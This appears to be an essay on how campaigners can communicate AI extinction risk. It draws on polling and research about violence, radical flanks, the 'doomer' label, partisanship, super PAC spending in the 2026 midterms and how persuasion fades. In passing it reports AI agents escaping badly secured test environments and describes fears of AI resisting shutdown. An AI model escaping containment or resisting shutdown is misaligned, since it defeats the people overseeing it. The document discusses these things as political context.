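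A law is made in public by people whom voters can remove, and a company can avoid the penalty by complying. None of this is true of a petrol bomb thrown at a house. A sceptic may still say that campaigners for laws and treaties accept force, because governments enforce those with police and sometimes armies. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The sceptic's point is fair against anyone who claims to want no coercion at all. Explaining how law differs from a violent attack takes about two sentences, so a speaker with only one minute should ask for a law and not describe the airstrike.

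### Whether heated language causes violence

The answer to the logical question doesn't settle the causal one, because a bad argument can still move someone, especially someone who is ill. Earlier in 2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument's pollsters that extinction from AI was likely. With more than 150 million registered voters in the United States, that would be more than 40 million people, nearly all of whom have done nothing violent about it. Belief in the danger is therefore far from enough to make someone attack, but it could still be one of several causes in a very rare case.

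Cases that rare are hard to study with experiments. If one listener in ten million turned violent, a study would need tens of millions of participants to detect it. Researchers therefore ask people whether they approve of violence, but approving of violence is different from committing it, and the answers need careful interpretation. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Westwood and colleagues used four survey experiments with 4,904 people to show that inattentive participants and vague questions inflate the figures. They estimated support for partisan violence at 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% across earlier estimates.

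With that caution, there is some evidence that even ordinary fighting words affect a few people. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe had Americans read campaign messages in which politicians either "fought" or worked for a policy. The violent metaphors raised support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. The average listener's reaction to a speech is therefore a poor guide to how it affects the most aggressive people in a large audience.

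The usual advice to campaigners not to dehumanize their opponents, for example by calling them vermin, is good but may not address the kind of violence at issue. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reported five experiments in which thinking of victims as less than human made people readier to harm them for gain, such as money, but not readier to harm them because they deserved it. Someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs a victim who can understand the punishment. A person who attacked an executive for endangering humanity would be acting to punish, and might see the executive as both guilty and fully human.

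Moral condemnation is therefore the more relevant worry. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, studied tweets from the 2015 protests in Baltimore over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man injured in police custody. More moral language in the tweets predicted more arrests in the hours that followed. In the paper's experiments, people found violence at a protest more acceptable when they saw the issue as a moral one and believed that others shared their view. The tweets may only have reflected anger that was already rising in the streets, but the experiments suggest that this isn't the full explanation. They also suggest that believing others agree matters, and a lone person with a grievance can get that belief from seeing hundreds of strangers call an attack "justified".

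None of these studies involved AI, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether warning people about extinction changes their views on violence. The best outside comparison is climate change. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about its existential stakes have not led to the attacks on oil executives one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalized people. This is only partly reassuring, because the public associates AI with a handful of famous men, while emissions come from billions of people and no one could imagine stopping them by attacking a single house.

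An attacker's mental illness doesn't rule out a role for ideas. *A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with members of terrorist groups. The odds of mental illness were about 13 times higher among those who acted alone. The lone terrorists still had causes, and many had made plans. Even if the defense is right about the accused's psychosis, nobody outside the case can say with any confidence why it took the form it did.

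Some wording carries a risk with very little benefit. When Geoffrey Miller asked an audience to treat AI developers as traitors to their nation and species, he ruled out violence, but states have traditionally executed traitors. Transformer reports that John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, once said on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. After clips of the remark surfaced, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him, a little over two weeks into his job as its director of public engagement. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down, which he could have said about as briefly.

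What a speaker says after the accusation probably matters too. "They're gambling with your life, and nobody is stopping them" leaves open who should stop them. "They're gambling with your life, and Congress can stop them" is just as angry, but the listener hears who should act. No study has compared these sentences, but the second is also a better request because it gives the listener something to ask for.

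### Do extremists hurt the moderates?

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderate ones. Extremists may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or the public may decide that moderates and extremists are all the same. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes given moderates more credibility. He thought the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticized its fringe. Fournes, who runs a moderate group, feared that attacks would make a peaceful movement look bad.

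Each side can cite experiments. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The description of the moderate group was always the same, so its extra support came purely from the contrast with the radical group.

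Two of the same researchers had earlier reported results that seem to contradict this. *The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, describes six experiments in which people read about protesters who either behaved moderately or did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. Extreme actions lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central aim in five. Both sets of results can hold if people withdraw support from whoever took the extreme action and from everyone they consider part of the same group. A moderate organization would then benefit only if people see it as separate from that group.

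The clearest case of radicals helping moderates outside the laboratory comes from Britain, where the group Just Stop Oil spent several days in November 2022 disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, an established, lawful environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else that month could have contributed to the rise. A larger example comes from the United States, where Herbert Haines showed in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that moderate civil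 rights organizations received much more money from outside donors as Black militancy grew in the 1960s.

But blocking a road is much less extreme than trying to kill someone, and the evidence gets worse for radicals as the violence increases. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2018), an experiment with 800 people, found that violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that in the 1960s, counties near nonviolent Black-led protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Wasow also studied the violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, using rainfall, which keeps people indoors, to separate the effect of the violence from other differences between places. He estimated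 that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) covers 106 nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. On average, having an armed movement alongside them did not help these campaigns succeed. Campaigns with an armed movement alongside them also tended to have lower participation, which may have hurt their chances indirectly.

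Even the favorable studies give little support to the premise that violence would lower the risk. Friends of the Earth gained less than three percentage points, after a disruption that was meant to be nonviolent, and the gain was in support for the organization rather than a change in the law. Groups that warn about AI are also less well placed to benefit from a contrast with radicals. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for fifty years, so people could tell it apart from the activists on the motorway. Few Americans could name an AI safety group. If someone first hears of PauseAI in a report about a firebomb that says the suspect posted on its forum, the group has no separate reputation to protect it. Condemning the violence promptly helps to establish one, and so does having condemned violence before any attack.

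### Opinion after the attack

Nobody seems to have published polling that used the same question about AI regulation, or about a group such as PauseAI, just before and just after April 10. The available figures show no obvious collapse in support. In Pew's June poll, two months after the attack, concern about AI was no lower than in 2023, and Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for independent safety standards in September. Gallup's monthly question also shows no jump in AI's rank as an issue.

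These polls could easily have missed a real effect. With two separate samples of 1,000 people and opinion split about evenly, a change has to exceed roughly four percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and the shift after the motorway protests was smaller than that. By September the public had also heard about the break-in at Hugging Face and a month of warnings from the industry, which could have hidden a loss of support in the spring. Support for safety rules and trust in the activists asking for them may also have changed independently, and none of these polls included a question about the activists.

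## How do opponents, parties and companies put the message to other uses?

An attack like the one on Altman's home makes it easy to blame everyone who warns about AI. Even without an attack, opponents can turn a warning against the people giving it by questioning their character or asking who pays them. One party can take up the warning so eagerly that the other rejects it. Allies can use the anger it stirs up to pass laws about something else. Anyone can save a prediction that names a date and quote it once the date has passed.

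### "Doomer"

In the 2000s, people used the word "doomer" for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial civilization, and around 2023 it caught on in arguments about AI. Because the word describes a temperament, someone who hears that "the doomers want a pause" learns that gloomy people want a pause but gets no reason to ask whether they are right.

An early example, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, quotes Sam Altman on the guns, gold and gas masks he keeps in case of catastrophe, and argues that he talks about danger to make OpenAI's products sound important. By November 2025 the label "doomer" had become "doomer industrial complex", which Roytburg (2025) covered in a Fortune article on David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics of the industry also use the word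 "doomer". Bender and Hanna, who host a podcast that mocks AI hype, were disappointed to see Senator Bernie Sanders going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space" when he warned that humanity could lose control of AI.

Some articles that use the "doomer" label also make a real argument. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* refers to "doomer circles", but its objection that a ban might block tools people need to survive, since advanced AI could help against pandemics and asteroids, doesn't depend on the label. The Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* relies on the word much more. It divides the debate between doomers and people "grounded in reality", and treats "alignment", "risk" and "safety" as loaded terms, which leaves hardly any words for stating the worry. It also claims that doomers think AI is becoming sentient,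 which the five-step argument doesn't require. Its best point is that the AI agents that got out of their test environments did so because people had secured those environments badly. A speaker can agree with that and still ask why the agents did what they did once they were out.

No published experiment seems to have measured how the label affects undecided listeners. The blogger thezvi, who disagrees with the opponents, thinks in *AI #189* that they now mainly attack anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists, to create negative polarization, where people reject an idea because they dislike those who hold it. He also thinks the tactic is working less and less well. Public concern about AI has not fallen as the label has spread, though it might have risen faster otherwise.

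The best defense against being called a doomer is a reason that doesn't depend on who gives it. "Maybe I am a doomer, but can they check what it's aiming at?" is short and returns to the subject. Campaigners also weaken their position when they make the argument personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers four arguments from Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, but says he will then move on to "directly impugning your honor". A reader who likes Pinker may stop before finishing the four answers.

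### Who profits from the warning?

In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (Talking Points Memo, October 2026), the site's founder, Josh Marshall, finds it puzzling that the AI industry tells people its product is essential and inevitable, and also that it might exterminate them within two or three years. He points to rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, overlapping groups that have worried about AI for years, and says they are everywhere among both the people developing AI and those raising the alarm.

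Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. Many people will look for a motive to explain this difference. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner has experienced nothing that makes the builders' warning plausible, so a sales trick may seem the simpler explanation.

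Critics suggest that AI companies have two motives for warning of extinction. One is marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful and therefore worth investing in. Emily Bender, a linguist, told the BBC that the warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". The other motive is distraction. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) says the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* similarly argues that talk about what AI might decide to do displaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. Experiments have not consistently found that extinction headlines distract the public in this way, but the companies might still hope they do.

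The other suspected motive is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $20 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue on the test and might be glad to pay, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson accuses Anthropic of wanting Washington to freeze its competitors in place before free models catch up. He sums up the case made by Sacks and Vice President JD Vance as a question: if you believe AI will end humanity, why are you running the company?

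Sacks had already called Anthropic's warnings a "sales pitch" and a "scare tactic", according to The Daily Wire. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, Sacks demanded a freeze on the company's first public share sale until the claims were investigated. If the warnings were meant to sell shares, they instead put the sale at risk. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and treated a warning from Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger as a threat, under the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

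There is some evidence that suspicion puts people off. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, but *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's supporting statement as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. In the Engagious dial tests, the executives' warnings did not move conservatives. Neither result shows how many people suspicion put off, and the conservatives may have had other reasons for their response.

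One reply is to look at what the warning cost the speaker. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, which Fortune (2026) thought protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. Another reply, from thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, is that companies using fear as marketing wouldn't discourage their employees from talking about it, and the most worried employees wouldn't keep resigning to speak. Hubinger spoke publicly while still at Anthropic, so the discouragement can't be complete.

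Political donations are also evidence against a single industry plot. OpenAI's president has given $25 million to a group that opposes strict rules, while Anthropic and its chief executive have funded the other side. People may still suspect that Anthropic expects to gain from regulation. A speaker can answer much of that suspicion by specifying rules that apply only to the largest developers, which would reduce any advantage Anthropic gained over start-ups.

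Some accusations are weaker than they seem. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. Its evidence consists largely of shared funders, past jobs, political donations and accounts on the movement's online forum. These connections show that people who worry about AI know and fund each other, but they would do so in a sincere campaign too. Voters may reasonably want to know that two congressmen who introduced AI bills after the Hugging Face break-in had taken donations from Anthropic, but the break-in happened regardless of who funded the response.

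Someone's motive gives listeners a reason to doubt their word, but much less reason to doubt an argument that listeners can check for themselves. A one-minute message is therefore most vulnerable to attacks on motive when it depends on "even the people building it say so." The message "They train it, and they can't read most of the result" is much less vulnerable, because anyone can ask a critic of the industry whether it's true.

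### How an issue gets a party

In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television ad calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called the ad one of the dumbest things he had done in years. By then Republican voters had come to see concern about the climate as a Democratic cause, though the science was no weaker.

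The political scientist Deborah Guber described this process in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). In her account, party leaders moved apart on global warming and their supporters followed, and the gap was widest among people who knew more about the issue, because they had also heard more about it from their own side. If she is right, explaining the risk is especially valuable before the parties take sides. A better explanation may not help much afterwards, because well-informed listeners are often the best at defending their side's position.

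AI had not divided political parties by 2024, and Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. That autumn they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, except for a control group, which read none. One statement promised that automation and AI would bring higher productivity and new jobs, another predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the third combined the two and called the future uncertain. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a real petition on Change.org.

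In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. That share fell by about 3 points after the optimistic or the balanced statement and didn't change significantly after the pessimistic one. Only about 3% of participants actually signed on the website.

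The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. Optimists shifted most after bad news and pessimists after good news, so people who signed a petition were more likely to choose a moderate one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from taking a strong position on AI, since it neither divides voters nor moves them to act. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on which policies people wanted.

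According to the paper's subtitle, politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the pessimistic statement, the closest to a campaigner's warning, didn't reduce it. All the statements were about jobs and the economy, so the experiment can't show how people react to a warning about losing control. It also didn't test the effect of hearing the message from a party leader people already loved or hated, which seems to have mattered most for climate change.

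By 2026 liberals were more worried about extinction than conservatives, but politicians were less clearly divided. Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican, showed a slide about the Hugging Face break-in at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. An enthusiastic observer quoted by thezvi called the hearing "extremely bipartisan" and reported that one senator asked whether to make it illegal for AI to improve itself. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi also quotes, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after his survey reminded people about competition with China.

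Dozens of Democrats won in the November midterms after running against the technology industry, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The winners include the Democrats who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California. Most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, but Republicans lost in many places for reasons unrelated to AI. The danger is that Republicans will come to see AI safety as an issue that helped Democrats win. Some conservative writers already make this connection. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* presents warnings about AI as a repeat of warnings about climate change.

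The AI industry supports candidates in both parties, so neither party can easily claim to be the only one standing up to it. This is a helpful difference from climate change, and a speaker can use it by naming a Republican and a Democrat who share the worry. Comparing AI to climate change will please some listeners and lead others to think the message isn't for them.

### Allies who want something else

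In the same November elections, 43 cities voted to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. That was a victory for people worried about electricity bills, noise or water. It probably did little about the danger of losing control of AI, because a company turned away by one city can build in another, and the system it trains there will be just as hard to check.

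Anger about jobs, art or chatbots can likewise lead to laws that don't reduce the risk of losing control of AI. A law that gets artists paid for their work, or keeps sexual chatbots away from children, may still be very good. To check whether it also reduces that risk, a campaigner can imagine a system that uses little power, is trained only on art that has been paid for and never has sexual conversations with children, but resists being switched off. If the law would let a company release that system, it doesn't address loss of control.

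Politicians have an incentive to pass laws of this kind, which answer the loudest complaints and leave the companies free to continue. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump's early AI policy was to remove barriers to development, but by March 2026 he was embracing some regulation of what bothered the public most, while still pursuing American dominance in AI. This is the best documented example here of a government choosing popular rules, but it can't show that stronger ones would have passed if campaigners had talked only about losing control of AI.

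Some of the candidates helped by safety money also talk mostly about issues other than losing control of AI. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of the biggest beneficiaries of a network that wants strict rules, promised after her victory to regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear-related risks, which may not cover an AI that nobody controls. Other politicians ask for what the most worried people want. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

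In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen warns people who care about AI's present harms not to organize under the name of AI safety, because doing so could create a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that lets companies keep collecting everyone's data. He fears that people worried about extinction will take over his cause, and they have the same fear about his allies.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who fear extinction and people who fear a few companies growing too powerful should work together, because both want to limit that power, even if for different reasons. It urges campaigners to meet them as equals in unions, churches and town halls. This is sound when the two groups want the same law, but when they don't, campaigners should say so before the vote. Soares thought legislators misread California's AI bill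 because its supporters had played down the danger, and an ally who has never heard about loss of control will misread the next bill in the same way.

### Dates that pass

Sceptics can still use a prediction years after it was made. In September 2026 Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. Newport treated the engineer's certainty as a reason to be less impressed by Coxon.

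Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists AI after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, which were all predicted to destroy civilization and haven't. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so a list like this can only contain failed predictions of extinction. That doesn't make the predictions any better, but it makes their failure weaker evidence than it looks. Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative.

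Ten safe years should count less against a forecaster who gave a low probability of disaster than against one who gave a high one. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 10% and that there is no danger at all. If ten years pass safely, the probability that the 10% figure was right falls only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If Hubinger had said 90%, and the listener had started with the same even odds, the probability that the 90% figure was right would fall to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55).

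But few people will do this calculation, and newspapers tend to drop the percentage and keep the date. Coxon's statement that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" will probably become "they said we'd be dead by 2030". Geoffrey Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. That is a deadline for legislation, not a prediction that everyone will die in a year. But if the year passes without a law, campaigners will have to say either that it's too late, which gives people no reason to help, or that the deadline was wrong.

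Sceptics make failed forecasts too. Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking, at each stage since about 2019, that AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent than it already was, though Pinker is his opponent and might describe his own views differently. Anyone who cites the engineer's mistake against today's warnings should also count the mistakes of people who expected progress to stop.

No study seems to have measured how much a failed AI forecast reduces trust in later ones, but speakers lose almost nothing by not giving a date. "Nobody knows when, so we should have the rules ready first" is as urgent as a forecast with a date, and it can't be proved wrong by a date passing.

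### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, foresaw several of these troubles in September 2025. Spelled out, the argument of Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, runs roughly like this:

1. AI safety advocates have won few recent policy battles, so some of them want public pressure to give politicians a reason to act.
2. That kind of pressure needs a large, organized group of voters who care a great deal about AI, and demands simple enough to unite them.
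3. The people who start such a movement can't control what it goes on to demand.
4. Because strategists and donors built it, opponents can call it astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. Experts and volunteers who had nothing to do with it will then lose credibility too.
5. So advocates shouldn't build one.

The third premise looks strong after a year in which the public directed much of its anger at data centers, and the Stanford Review's investigation is the sort of attack that the fourth predicts. But the conclusion also requires that advocates would do better by staying among experts. The premises don't show this, and advocates could do worse. Much of the anger would also exist without advocates, so keeping quiet wouldn't remove it. Few of the people who voted against a data center needed an AI safety group to tell them about their electricity bill.

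Some critics object on principle that if AI might kill everyone, everyone has a right to hear about it, and a few experts shouldn't decide that the public can't be trusted with the news. Leicht accepts that people may take an interest and take part, but he opposes engineering their interest as a strategy. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and it hardly applies to someone who explains the risk to a stranger for a minute and lets the stranger decide what to do.

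The more practical objection is that if the public says nothing, politicians will hear mainly from the companies. Transformer similarly argues that AI safety advocates may not succeed without support from a much wider public. The 2026 elections are a good test of how much the companies can achieve with their money.

### What the money bought in 2026

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It says it raised $125 million in its first months (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). It has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed a few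 months later. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

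These figures come from NDTV Profit, and the total for Public First is the group's own. The side that wants stricter rules spent more. Some of its money also comes from an AI company's founder, so people can still suspect its motives. Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats.

The fiercest contest was a June primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, was running for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone, out of $50.7 million on all primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores lost, but the spending made him famous, and he said afterwards that it had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second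 donation of $25 million.

After that the networks were more careful. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. One exception was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost a seat her party had expected to keep. In Florida the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

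All this money was small beside Elon Musk's, which The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts at more than $445 million. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election and plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so it would be a mistake to conclude that voters beat the lobby. The group also has the easier task, because it can stop a new law at any one stage, while supporters have to get it through both houses of Congress and past the president. The group's spokesman pointed out that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

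An AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete said that congressional staff routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. Some OpenAI employees object that people should judge the company by what it says and does in public.

Voters' views on AI may matter more than they did. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. At most 1% name technology as the country's biggest problem, but the exit poll question also covered data centers. In Shor's ranking, AI was still only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, although its importance to voters had risen as much in one week of the autumn as in the whole previous year.

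### Wording that invites trouble and wording that resists it

The suggestions below follow from the cases above. Nobody has tested them against each other, and a determined opponent can misuse any sentence.

| Use | Wording that invites it | Wording that resists it |
|---|---|---|
| The "doomer" label | "We're all going to die." | "They can't fully check what it's aiming at, and it might not let us switch it off." |
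| Suspicion of motive | "Even the people building it say it could kill us." | "Don't take the companies' word for it. Let independent inspectors look." |
| Party capture | "It's the new climate change." | "Republicans and Democrats in Congress are both asking about this." |
| Capture by allies | "Stop the data centers." | "Nobody should build AI smarter than people until outsiders can show it's controllable." |
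| Failed forecasts | "We have a year left." | "Nobody knows when, so we should have the rules ready first." |

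## What makes an understanding last?

Careful wording helps only while the listener remembers something of it. Most experiments on messages about AI measured people's reactions on the same day, so they can't show whether any change lasted. Researchers who followed people for weeks on other subjects, such as care for the elderly and the European Union, found that one message can lose most of its effect in that time, especially if people hear the opposite view.

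### How fast a shift fades

Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, had 296 Dutch people read invented news stories about a plan to spend more on elderly care. Some people read only about its advantages and others only about its disadvantages. Half of the experiment used a single article, and the other half used four articles with the same slant, spread over two weeks. The effect of the slant is the gap in opinion between the two sets of readers, on a scale from 1 to 7:

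| | Right after the first article | After two weeks | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Four articles | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.48 |

In a study by Lecheler and colleagues, a single article lost about 70% of its effect in two weeks and all of it in six. They write that the effect was still detectable at two weeks, but their table shows no significant difference by then. *Getting real* (2011), an earlier Dutch experiment with 625 people, tracked effects for up to two weeks and called them "surprisingly persistent". *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of such studies, found that most detected some effect after the first day, but how long it lasted depended heavily on whether people also met competing frames. The review found little research on how long effects on emotions or behavior last, which matters to anyone relying on fear or anger.

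Suppose a listener puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and a one-minute message raises her estimate to 18%. If the 8-point shift halves each week, 8 × (1/2)ⁿ points remain after *n* weeks. This is close to the result for the single Dutch article, where 29% of the effect remained after two weeks, compared with the 25% that weekly halving would leave. The table shows her estimate if she hears nothing more, if she hears a second message of equal strength in week 2, and if she instead hears an equally strong sceptical message in week 3.

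| Week | One message | Second message in week 2 | Sceptic in week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 6.5% |

If she had heard the speaker and the sceptic on the same day, their effects would have canceled out and left her at 10%. But she heard the sceptic three weeks later, when the speaker's effect had almost completely faded.

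Chong and Druckman found this pattern in two experiments (*Dynamic Public Opinion*, 2010). Opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

*Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) reports a similar reversal. In that experiment, 1,324 Dutch people read about either the economic opportunities or the economic risks of having Bulgaria and Romania in the European Union. Two weeks later, some of them read an article with the opposite slant. On a 7-point scale, support fell from 4.46 to 3.51 among those who had started with the opportunities and rose from 3.38 to 3.94 among those who had started with the risks. Both groups had now read the same two articles, but the group that had been more supportive was now less supportive than the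 other. Each of these groups had only 25 to 33 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but opinion moved toward the latest article at every interval tested, from fifteen minutes to two weeks.

Reaching a stranger before the sceptics do therefore helps less than a speaker might hope. The speaker has to leave the listener with an understanding that they will still have when they hear from a sceptic.

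### Reasons outlast impressions

Two people who are equally persuaded by an argument today can differ greatly a month later in how strongly they still hold the opinion. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, attributes this to how much each person thought about the argument. People examine an argument's merits, which the model calls elaboration, when the subject matters to them and they have the time and knowledge to follow. They compare the argument with what they already know, which connects their new opinion to many other things in memory. People who can't or don't want to make that effort rely on cues, such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert, and have little reason to keep the opinion once they forget the cue.

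In *Personality and Persuasion* (1992), Haugtvedt and Petty found that people who enjoy thinking and people who avoid it changed their opinions about equally after reading a message. Two days later, those who enjoy thinking had kept more of the change, and in another experiment they were better at resisting an opposing message. Researchers can't assign personalities at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference. Chong and Druckman offer better evidence on that point because they prompted some participants to judge each argument as they read it. Those participants had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier.

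"Nobel laureates are worried" is a cue, and it may be the first thing a listener forgets. A question such as "If you'd trained one of these systems, how would you find out what it was aiming at?" can make the listener think. But a person who thinks hard about a weak argument will notice that it is weak, so a speaker should ask such a question only about the strongest part of the case.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people store a message in two forms at once. They store the exact words and numbers, called the verbatim form, and the simple meaning they took from it, called the gist. The verbatim form fades sooner, and people mostly use the gist when they make decisions. In a 1967 experiment, Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages and then tested them on one sentence. After less than half a minute of further listening,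 they seldom noticed a change in wording that kept the meaning, but they still noticed a change in meaning.

Two people can take different gists from the same sentence. Someone who hears "a 10% chance of extinction" may remember "it probably won't happen" or "experts think we could all die", and both are fair summaries. A speaker who gives a number should therefore also say what they take it to mean. The best long-term test of teaching the gist comes from sex education. Reyna and Mills (2014) randomly assigned 734 teenagers to a standard course, a version rewritten to bring out the gist, or an unrelated course. The rewritten version did better than the standard one on several measures, and some of its benefits were still detectable a year later. But those teenagers spent many hours in class, so the result doesn't show that the effect of one well-chosen sentence would last a year.

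A gist can be a bare conclusion ("AI could kill everyone") or include a cause ("they can't fully check what it's aiming at"). There is good reason to include the cause. Baden and Lecheler (2012) argue in *Fleeting, Fading, or Far-Reaching?* that a frame has a lasting effect only if it leaves durable traces in what a person knows. Someone who remembers the cause can work out the conclusion again after forgetting it.

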